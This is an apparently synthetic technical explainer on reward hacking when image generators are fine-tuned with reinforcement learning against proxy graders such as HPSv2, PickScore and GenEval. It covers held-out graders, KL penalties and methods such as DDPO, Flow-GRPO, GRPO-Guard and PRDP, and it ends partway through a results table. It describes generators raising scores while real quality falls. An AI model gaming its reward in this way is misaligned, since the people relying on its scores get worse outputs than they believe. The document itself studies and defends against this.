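# Reward hacking when generators are fine-tuned on black-box graders, and methods that resist it

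## Generators, graders and what a score without a gradient allows

In reward fine-tuning, a pretrained generative model, the generator, makes images or text from a written prompt. A second program, the grader, gives each output a number, the reward, and training changes the generator so that its later outputs score higher. Developers do this because pretraining only teaches a generator to imitate its training data, and users often want something else, such as an unusual combination of objects or a picture that people find attractive.

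Many graders return only a score, so they are black boxes to the trainer. The score is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how much people like the output or whether it complies with a safety policy. A generator can sometimes raise the score while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes a little of it at a time. At each step a neural network takes the current noisy image and the prompt and computes a mean, roughly its estimate of a slightly cleaner image. The sampler adds a small dose of fresh Gaussian noise to that mean, and the result goes into the next step. The whole sequence, from the starting noise x_T to the finished image x_0, is the denoising trajectory. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, use 50 such steps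 and write each one as a Gaussian distribution:

$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\,\mu_\theta(x_t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here c is the prompt, θ stands for the generator's weights, μ is the mean that the network computes, and the noise level σ_t is fixed in advance. The probability density of a Gaussian has a simple formula, and the density of a chain is the product of the densities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

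$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2}+C$$

The constant C does not depend on the weights, so anyone with a stored trajectory can compute its log-likelihood by measuring how far the sampled image is from the predicted mean at each step.

The same sum can also compare two models. For example, suppose the sampler lands on 1.0 in a one-dimensional step with σ = 0.5, where the generator in training predicted 0.8 and the original model, the reference, predicted 0.5. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25. Dividing each by 2σ² gives 0.08 and 0.50, and the difference, 0.42, is the log-ratio of the two models for that step. The generator in training therefore gives the step about one and a half times the reference's density. Adding up the log-ratios of all the steps gives the log-ratio of the trajectory.

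The probability of the finished image alone is an integral over every trajectory of intermediate images that could end in it, and nobody can compute that integral exactly for a model of useful size. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *ImageReward* that, because diffusion models yield no likelihood for their outputs, they could not adopt the reinforcement learning used for language models. Deng and colleagues get around this by treating the whole trajectory as the model's output, as two earlier methods, DDPO and DPOK, had done.

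Language models do not have this difficulty. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token, so the exact probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

Several newer image generators are flow models, which ordinarily follow a deterministic path once the starting noise is drawn. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models can also run with a sampler that adds noise along the way, and the step-by-step treatment then applies to them too.

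### The graders in common use

Most graders of human preference build on CLIP, a model that encodes an image and a text separately as vectors and compares them. HPSv2 is CLIP fine-tuned on 645,090 human choices between images made from the same prompt. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) told annotators to prefer the more attractive and less distorted image even when the other fitted the prompt better, and to use the prompt mainly when the two looked about equally good. So although HPSv2 takes the prompt as input, it learned from choices that put looks first. It also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a 512 by 512 image loses about four fifths of its pixels before scoring.

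PickScore has the same architecture but was trained on different data. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people generated images for their own purposes and clicked on the one they liked better. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples. It matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) did not know what the original user had in mind, and the test set holds only 500 examples, so the gap is about a dozen examples. They also noticed that PickScore sometimes scores a prettier image above one that is more faithful to the prompt.

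ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model, and combines image and text features by cross-attention before computing a score. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons from trained annotators, who first rated each image for fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. ImageReward's scores matched the annotators' preferences in 65.1% of held-out comparisons, about the rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

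The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, it does not take the prompt as input, so a picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a bicycle. On HPSv2's test set, it picked the preferred image 76.8% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. On PickScore's test set, it scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50% there because ties earn partial credit. A predictor that ignores the prompt could hardly do so well on the HPSv2 data unless annotators chose mostly by looks.

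These graders' scores also depend little on whether the objects in an image are structurally sound. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images for *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, each pairing a clean image with one that had visible structural faults. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, ImageReward in 133 and the aesthetic predictor in only 84.

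*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether images match their prompts, using 553 templated prompts such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]". Bounding boxes from an object detector show whether the requested objects are present, how many there are and which is to the left of which. CLIP then classifies the colour of each cut-out object. Each image either passes or fails. The procedure does not measure whether the image is sharp, attractive or realistic, as long as the detector recognises the objects.

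GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Ghosh and colleagues traced errors to objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind and clip art, and *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval's detector often misses objects in plain view. These errors matter now that fine-tuned generators score close to the maximum. The best GenEval score in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is 0.97, and the last few points of such a score lie within GenEval's own error. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds that a generator that follows prompts better may not reach a near-perfect score, because the detector marks some correct images as wrong. GenEval's successor, GenEval2, replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers questions about the image.

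A pass-or-fail score provides little information for training, so researchers give partial credit. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives the counting reward as one minus the relative error, so an image with three dogs earns 0.75 when the prompt asks for four. For position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for containing the right objects and the rest for having them in the right arrangement or colour. Text-recognition accuracy works similarly. A program reads the lettering in the image and compares it with the words the prompt asked for, ignoring the rest of the picture.

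### Black-box and differentiable graders

HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor are neural networks with public weights. A trainer can therefore compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the score. ReFL, the training method that Xu and colleagues propose alongside ImageReward, shows how this works:

1. The sampler runs from noise to a randomly chosen late step, between the 30th and 40th of 40, without storing gradients.
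2. It takes one more step with gradients switched on and jumps from there to an estimate of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores the estimate, and backpropagation carries the gradient of the score through the grader and into the generator's weights.

Xu and colleagues chose late steps because the scores of such estimates are uniformly low for the first 15 steps and reliably separate good images from bad only after about 30. They also mix in the ordinary pretraining loss because the generator otherwise quickly overfits to the grader.

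None of this works with GenEval, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the count of dogs unchanged and occasionally flips it from three to four, so there is no gradient to follow. Text recognition has the same problem because it ends in a comparison of letters. A commercial model behind a paid interface may be differentiable on its owner's servers, but the customer receives only the answer.

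Graders of language models vary even more. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists trained scorers, language models prompted as judges, fixed rules, and tools such as compilers. Some of these return a written critique or a choice between two answers, which the trainer may have to convert into a number. Text adds another obstacle because it consists of discrete tokens, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

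With only a score, a trainer can still generate several outputs, score them, and make the better ones more probable. Policy gradients do this directly. Any such method requires a probability that can be computed and adjusted, which is why the likelihood of the trajectory matters for diffusion models. The approach is less efficient than backpropagation because each image yields one number, while a gradient gives a direction for every pixel. But it works with any grader that returns a score, and trainers may choose it even when the grader is differentiable. Deng and colleagues, for example, use only the scores from HPSv2 and PickScore.

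Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier work that direct access to gradients makes hacking easier. That may be right, but withholding the gradient does not by itself prevent hacking.

### Reward hacking and the held-out grader

Using a formal definition from earlier work, He and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a reference model, if some generator that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward. This definition is hard to apply because nobody has a formula for the true reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgment in its place, defining hacking as what occurs when scores rise and people find the images worse.

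He and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps, with text-recognition accuracy as the only reward and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then scored the fine-tuned model with measures not used in training.

| Measure | Original model | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text-recognition accuracy (the reward) | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 |
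| Aesthetic predictor | 5.07 | 4.67 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) | 9.70 | 8.11 |
| Diversity of images for one prompt | 21.84 | 18.15 |

The pictures had become noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The grader's scores were not necessarily wrong, and the lettering may well have improved as much as they suggest, but the qualities that the score did not measure got worse.

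A measure kept out of training in this way is called a held-out grader. It exposes hacking because the generator was not trained to raise its score. If quality had really improved, the held-out score should also rise, or at least hold steady. The practice is now common. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), for instance, reports several general quality scores on a separate set of prompts to check for damage that the reward does not measure.

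A held-out grader can reveal reward hacking only to the extent that it is independent of the grader used in training. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor's score rose along with the reward, while measures of whether the image matched the prompt fell. A researcher who had held out only the aesthetic predictor would have missed this. Both graders build on CLIP and favour attractive pictures. As a precaution, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a vision-language model from a different family answer the same questions as the official judge. This can catch mistakes peculiar to the official judge, but not faults that the questions don't cover.

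### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Hacking usually takes the generator away from where it started, and the standard measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-ratio between generator and reference over the generator's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a prompt can lead to only two outcomes, a photograph or a painting, and the reference model q makes each half the time. If the fine-tuned generator p makes photographs 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the two models agree, it is zero. If the reference instead makes paintings only 1% of the time and the generator makes them half the time, the divergence rises to about 1.61, because the generator often produces what the reference almost never does. The order of the models also matters, since swapping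 them in the 90% case gives about 0.51 instead of 0.37.

Many training methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Deng and colleagues say this penalty preserves the original model's general ability and keeps the images close to those on which the grader is accurate. For a diffusion model, they cannot compute the divergence between the distributions of finished images, for the same reason that they cannot compute the probability of a single image, so they use the divergence between trajectories. This is never smaller than the divergence between images, because two models can produce the same images through different trajectories. The generator is therefore penalized for some changes that do not show in the finished images.

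## Reinforcement learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning treats denoising as a series of decisions, each of which is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the grader scores the finished image. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Generate several images for a prompt and keep every intermediate image.
2. Send the finished images to the grader.
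3. Subtract a baseline, usually the average score for that prompt, from each score. The result is the image's advantage, which is positive for an above-average image and negative for a below-average one.
4. Change the weights so that the steps behind above-average images become more probable and the steps behind below-average images become less probable.

### The policy gradient

The formula for the last operation is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for whatever makes the decisions, here the generator):

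$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

J is the average reward and A is the advantage. Each term of the sum is the direction to move the weights to make that denoising step more probable. The grader's gradient does not appear because changing the weights changes how often each image occurs but doesn't change the image's score. The only gradient the trainer needs is therefore that of the generator's log-probability, averaged over samples.

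For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the predicted mean μ is (x_{t-1} − μ)/σ². This vector points from the mean to the sample x_{t-1}, so the update moves the mean towards samples that led to high-scoring images and away from those that led to low-scoring ones.

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt from the same starting noise, so all four have the same predicted mean at the first step. In a one-dimensional example, that mean might be 0.8, with σ = 0.5. The made-up scores below have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.187. Each image's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

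| Image | Score | Advantage | First step landed at | Slope | Push on the mean (advantage × slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.53 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.64 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.07 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.28 |

The average push is 0.48, so the update raises the mean. If the mean itself were the trained weight, a learning rate of 0.1 would move it from 0.80 to about 0.85. Image D contributes as much as image A, because a low-scoring image with a value below the mean is also evidence for raising the mean.

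### Why the estimate is noisy

Image C landed even higher than A and scored badly, so it pushes the mean down, though its low score may have nothing to do with the first step. If C had landed at 0.6 and earned the same score, the average push would have been 0.75 instead of 0.48. Real images have many thousands of dimensions and take dozens of steps to generate, but the trainer gets only one score for each image. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an image's advantage has the same value at every denoising step, so a step that spoiled the picture gets the same credit as one that saved it. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) counts this among the main difficulties of the approach. These chance effects average out only over a large number of samples.

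The baseline removes some of the noise. Without it, the raw scores would replace the advantages, and the average push in the example would be 0.15. Adding 10 to every score would then leave the ranking of the images unchanged but raise the push to 1.15, because the four landing points happen to average slightly above 0.8 and large scores magnify that chance difference. With the baseline, the push is 0.48 with or without the added 10.

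Each prompt should also have its own baseline. A generator may score 0.9 nearly every time on "a cat" and 0.2 on "seven cats". If the baseline were the average over both prompts, nearly every picture of one cat would count as a success, and even the best picture of seven cats would count as a failure.

A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that the update rewards tiny differences in score even when all the images for a prompt are about equally good. For example, scores of 0.509, 0.506, 0.505 and 0.504 give exactly the same advantages as those in the table. Such small differences may be quirks of the grader.

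### Importance ratios and clipping

The policy gradient is correct only for images that the current weights produced. After a single update the weights have changed, and the trainer would have to throw the images away. To get several updates from one batch, trainers multiply each step's contribution by an importance ratio:

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

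Here "old" means the weights that generated the batch. If the new weights make a step 10% more probable than the old ones did, the step counts 1.1 times as much, because it appears less often in the stored batch than it would in one generated by the new weights. The correction becomes unreliable when the two sets of weights differ a lot, because a few steps with huge ratios then dominate.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, deals with this by clipping. For each step, training maximises

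$$\min\big(r_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, image A's steps contribute to the gradient until their ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the expression is flat, so the gradient is zero. For image D, whose advantage is negative, the steps stop contributing once their ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio of a step with positive advantage falls below 0.8, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and training can still raise it.

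### DDPO and DPOK

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied these techniques to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In each round the generator made 256 images, each in 50 denoising steps. They normalised each score using the running mean and standard deviation of scores for its prompt, split the batch into four parts and made one update with each. They had to set the clipping range ε to 0.0001, far below the usual value in other reinforcement-learning tasks. A variant without importance ratios, which made one update per round, did slightly worse.

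The rewards included the size of the compressed image file, which users can't request through a prompt because captions rarely mention it. The generator learned to make small files by leaving out backgrounds and smoothing what remained. DDPO reached higher scores on file size and on the LAION aesthetic predictor than reward-weighted regression, which applies ordinary denoising training to the generator's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight. Black and colleagues attribute the difference to DDPO's use of the exact probability of each denoising step, while the weighted method relies on an approximate bound on the likelihood of the whole image.

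In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed nearly the same policy gradient and added a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, summed over the denoising steps. For runs with many prompts, they also trained a second network, a value function, to reduce noise in the policy gradient. With ImageReward as the grader and 104 prompts, the average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and the aesthetic score, which they did not train on, rose from 5.39 to 5.43.

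In most of their experiments, though, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each prompt. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. ImageReward gave such pictures low scores, and after training, the model drew flowers.

Black and colleagues trained one model on four of the DPOK prompts with no KL penalty, and after 20,000 graded images it reached higher ImageReward scores than DPOK. The comparison is rough because they took DPOK's figures from its paper and used different settings. By 25,000 graded images, the held-out aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall.

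Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they become unstable when the set of prompts is not small, and gives fewer than 100 prompts as an example of a small set. Black and colleagues trained on 398 prompts, but each was the name of an animal. Instability on large and varied prompt sets also helped motivate PRDP, the regression method that Deng and colleagues compared with DDPO.

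### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

By 2025 the leading open image generators were flow models, whose fixed path gives a step no useful probability to raise and leaves nothing to explore beyond the choice of starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue and colleagues published the same remedy in the same month, and both groups describe themselves as first. They replace the fixed path with a noisy one. In Flow-GRPO, a step of length h from noise level t is

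$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

where v is the velocity that the network computes and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. (Here t runs from 1, pure noise, to 0, the finished image.) With σ set to zero this is the ordinary path. The term with σ² compensates for the added noise by pulling the image towards more probable ones, so that with small enough steps the mix of images at every noise level stays as it was. Each step is now Gaussian, and its log-probability is as easy to compute as a diffusion model's.

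The amount of noise has to be tuned. Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning because the images for a prompt hardly differed. Too much ruined the images, so they all scored zero and training failed.

The "GRPO" in both names stands for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm first used to train language models. The generator makes a group of outputs for each prompt, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and GRPO uses the group's mean and standard deviation to convert scores into advantages, as in the table above. It does not use a value function or a running average. Its clipped objective is the same as PPO's.

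Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, both with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and its text-recognition accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator also drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. They tried other update rules with the same groups of images, including ordinary training on the best image of each group, but none matched the policy gradient.

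DanceGRPO differs in several ways. It starts all images in a group from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues saw unstable training and reward hacking in video generators when the starting noise varied. A likely reason is that varying the noise causes some of the differences in score, and training can't change the noise. They use more than 10,000 prompts. With several graders, they compute an advantage for each and add them up, so that a grader with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate the total. They also dropped the KL penalty, reporting that it made little difference.

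On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DanceGRPO raised the score on HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, from 0.239 to 0.365. In the same comparison, DDPO reached 0.297 and ReFL, which backpropagates through the grader, reached 0.357, so the lack of a gradient did not put DanceGRPO at a disadvantage here. Training also worked with only a pass-or-fail score, set by a threshold of 0.28.

### GRPO-Guard and one-sided clipping

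Clipping should stop training from pushing too hard on any one sample, but Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, argue that in flow models it works on only one side. Let Δμ be the old predicted mean minus the new one, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at the step. Then the logarithm of the importance ratio is

$$\log r_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t}$$

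The second term is random and averages zero. The first is never positive, so any change to the weights makes the typical ratio smaller than 1. The effect is small in one dimension. With σ = 0.5 and a mean that has moved by 0.1, the first term is −0.02 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. If 10,000 pixel values each moved by 0.1, the first term would be −200 and the second would have a standard deviation of only 20, because the negative parts add up while the random parts largely cancel. Real updates are far smaller, but they shift the ratio in the same direction.

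Wang and colleagues describe this as the mean ratio falling below 1, but their derivation shows that the mean log ratio falls below 0. An exact ratio still averages 1 over the old generator's samples, because a few large values offset the many small ones. How often clipping happens depends on the typical ratio, and they measured this directly. In Flow-GRPO, the ratio never exceeded the upper limit at any step, so clipping never stopped an update towards a high-scoring image. Ratios did fall below the lower limit, but only at the final, least noisy step.

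The noise level also affects the spread of the ratios, so a single clip range is too tight for the late steps and too loose for the early ones. Gradient size varied about twentyfold between steps.

GRPO-Guard adds the missing ‖Δμ‖²/2σ² back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by σ, which leaves only −Δμ·ε. It also reweights the steps, which reduces the variation in gradient size to about 2.5-fold. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without these changes. The held-out score below averages HPSv2, ImageReward and a third preference grader, UnifiedReward, each scaled so that the original model scores 1.

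| Generator and method | Reward | Reward reached, without → with GRPO-Guard | Held-out score, without → with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text recognition | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
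| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text recognition | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

At nearly equal rewards, GRPO-Guard had the higher held-out score every time. People also preferred its image quality in comparisons of 100 image pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks. The gain is partial, since the generator trained on GenEval with Flow-GRPO still ended with a held-out score well below the original model's. The PickScore row is weaker evidence because its held-out graders measure much the same thing as the reward. Their scores rose even for plain Flow-GRPO, which had come to produce nearly identical faces from one image to the next.

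The test has two limitations. Wang and colleagues left out the KL penalty everywhere, so they did not compare GRPO-Guard with the version of Flow-GRPO that Liu and colleagues recommend. They also lowered the learning rate for GRPO-Guard on Stable Diffusion from 0.0003 to 0.0001, to suit GRPO-Guard's different gradients. But a separate experiment on text recognition supports their explanation, because correcting only the mean of the log-ratio considerably slowed the fall in the held-out score.

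### The cost of whole trajectories

Each round of DDPO takes 12,800 denoising steps to make 256 images. The trainer then has to run the network on all those steps again with gradients. The intermediate images take little memory, but backpropagation also needs the network's internal activations, which are large. The trainer can save memory by processing the steps one at a time and adding up the gradients, but training then takes longer. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), memory limits restricted a DDPO baseline to two denoising steps.

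Most of the speedup comes from using fewer denoising steps. Liu and colleagues generate images in 10 steps during training and 40 steps afterwards, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but the update depends only on which images in a group are better. Xue and colleagues skip a random 40% of the steps when they compute gradients. Training on only the noisiest 30% gave worse results, although those steps contributed most to learning.

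Training still takes a lot of computing power. Flow-GRPO ran on 24 Nvidia A800 processors and DanceGRPO on between 8 and 64 H800s, with video needing the most. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses trajectories from earlier versions of the generator and corrects the mismatch with importance ratios. Some other methods add fresh noise to finished images and train on those, so they need no trajectories.

### What restrains the generator

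The policy gradient raises the probability of images that score above average, whether they are better or score high only because of a weakness in the grader. Baselines and importance ratios make these updates more accurate, which helps the generator exploit a faulty grader as much as it helps the generator learn from a good one.

Sampling partly limits reward hacking, because training can only reinforce images that the generator produces, and an exploit that never appears in a sample can't be reinforced. With backpropagation through the grader, the gradient can point towards an exploit before any sample contains it. But each reinforcement learning update also changes what the generator produces, so an exploit that was out of reach at the start may become common later. Fan and colleagues argue in favour of reinforcement learning that it can find images unlike anything the pretrained model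 makes, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of the model's own images cannot.

Clipping limits how far the generator can move from the weights that produced the current batch. Newer weights produce the next batch, so the limit moves with the generator, and many small, permitted changes can still add up to a ruined model. GRPO-Guard makes the limit work in both directions, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove hacking that comes from the grader's faults.

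In DPOK and Flow-GRPO, only the KL penalty keeps the generator close to the pretrained model. Black and colleagues used no such penalty, and for their example images they chose by eye the last version of each model before it deteriorated. Xue and colleagues found that the penalty makes little difference, but their own results cast some doubt on this. When they trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and its images looked oily. The same reward raised the GenEval score of the much weaker Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.421 to 0.521, so the damage may depend on how good the generator was before this training. Adding a second grader, the CLIP score, which measures how well image and prompt match, raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.687.

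## Supervised regression on reward differences

DPOK and Flow-GRPO train with a policy gradient and add the KL penalty as an extra term. The best possible generator under a KL penalty has a known formula, so a second family of methods fits the generator to that formula by supervised regression instead of using a policy gradient.

### The exponential tilt

Write π for the generator, π_ref for the reference model and x for an output of one fixed prompt. The goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

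$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the generator's own outputs, so both terms fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\Big]$$

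The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total, the normaliser Z, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the generator π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best generator. π* is an exponential tilt of the reference model, so each output's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

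Suppose a prompt can produce only a painting, which scores 0.35, or a photograph, which scores 0.25. With a beta of 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of a painting by exp(0.10/0.05), or about 7.4. If the reference model makes paintings 50% of the time, the tuned generator makes them 88% of the time. If the reference model makes them 1% of the time, the rate rises to about 7%. With a beta of 0.01, the multiplier is about 22,000, and even the 1% rate rises to more than 99%.

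The tilt cannot produce an output that has zero probability under the reference. But it does not depend on why an output scored well. If the grader overrates paintings by 0.1, the best generator under the penalty makes as many paintings as it would if they deserved the higher score.

### From the tilt to a squared error

Nobody can compute Z for an image generator, because that would require a score for every image the generator could make. Taking logarithms separates Z from the rest:

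$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

Z is the same for all outputs of one prompt, so it cancels when one output's equation is subtracted from another's. The best generator therefore satisfies, for any two outputs a and b,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The trainer can compute everything in this equation for the current generator. Let s be an output's log-ratio under the current weights. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides:

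$$\ell=\Big(s_a-s_b-\frac{r_a-r_b}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

With rewards of 0.35 and 0.25 and a beta of 0.05, the target is 2.0. If the current log-ratios are 0.3 and −0.1, the predicted difference is 0.4, and the loss is (0.4 − 2.0)² = 2.56. Training reduces the loss by making a more probable relative to b. If the difference exceeds 2.0, the loss grows again, and training reduces the difference. A policy gradient without a penalty, by contrast, keeps making a more probable for as long as a scores above average.

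The loss on a single pair constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of 1.0 and −1.0 give zero loss, but so do −3.0 and −5.0, where the generator has become less likely to make either image. Deng and colleagues prove that zero loss on every possible pair determines the log-ratios themselves, because the generator's probabilities must add up to 1. In practice, though, training uses only a sample of pairs.

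Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for language models, cancels Z in the same way. It learns from pairs in which someone has marked the better answer, while regression also uses the difference between the two scores.

### PRDP

Deng and colleagues call their version for diffusion models proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP). Each round has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the current generator, the snapshot.
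2. Use the snapshot to make several images for each prompt in a batch, and keep the denoising trajectories.
3. Send the finished images to the grader.
4. For every pair of images made from the same prompt, compute the squared error above, with the pretrained model as the reference.
5. Update the weights once or several times, then discard the images.

In the small runs, each round uses 32 prompts with 16 images each (120 pairs per prompt) and makes ten updates. In the large runs, each round uses 64 prompts with eight images each (28 pairs per prompt) and makes one update. The grader scores 512 images per round in both cases.

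Using the log-ratio of the whole trajectory instead of the finished image changes PRDP's objective, since the divergence between trajectories has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{images})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths leading to the same image})\big]$$

The second part is never negative, so subtracting the trajectory divergence gives a lower bound on the original objective. At the ideal solution, the bound equals the original objective. The reward depends only on the finished image, so the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all paths to an image by the same factor. The paths keep their relative probabilities, so the second part is zero, and the finished images have the same tilted distribution as under the original objective.

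A diffusion model usually cannot reach this ideal, for a reason Deng and colleagues do not discuss. Some starting noise leads to better images, and an exact tilt would draw that noise more often. PRDP trains only the denoising steps and always draws the starting noise from the same Gaussian distribution, so some error generally remains.

"Proximal" in PRDP refers to clipping, which limits how far each step's log-ratio can usefully move from its value under the snapshot. PRDP computes the squared error with and without this limit and trains on the larger of the two.

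In the example, suppose each image's log-ratio can move by at most 0.1. The clipped prediction can then rise from 0.4 to at most 0.6, where its error is 1.96. If the weights move further and the unclipped prediction reaches 0.8, the unclipped error falls to 1.44. But the loss uses the larger error, so it stays at 1.96 and further movement doesn't reduce it. If the weights move in the wrong direction, the unclipped error is larger, so training can correct the move.

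### PRDP compared with DDPO

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with PRDP and with DDPO, using the same number of rounds and graded images for both methods. The small runs used 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a squirrel". The large runs used more than 100,000 prompts from the HPSv2 dataset. They trained separate models on two graders, HPSv2 and PickScore, and scored each model with the grader used to train it.

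| Prompts | Grader | Original model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 animals, seen in training | HPSv2 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| 45 animals, seen in training | PickScore | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
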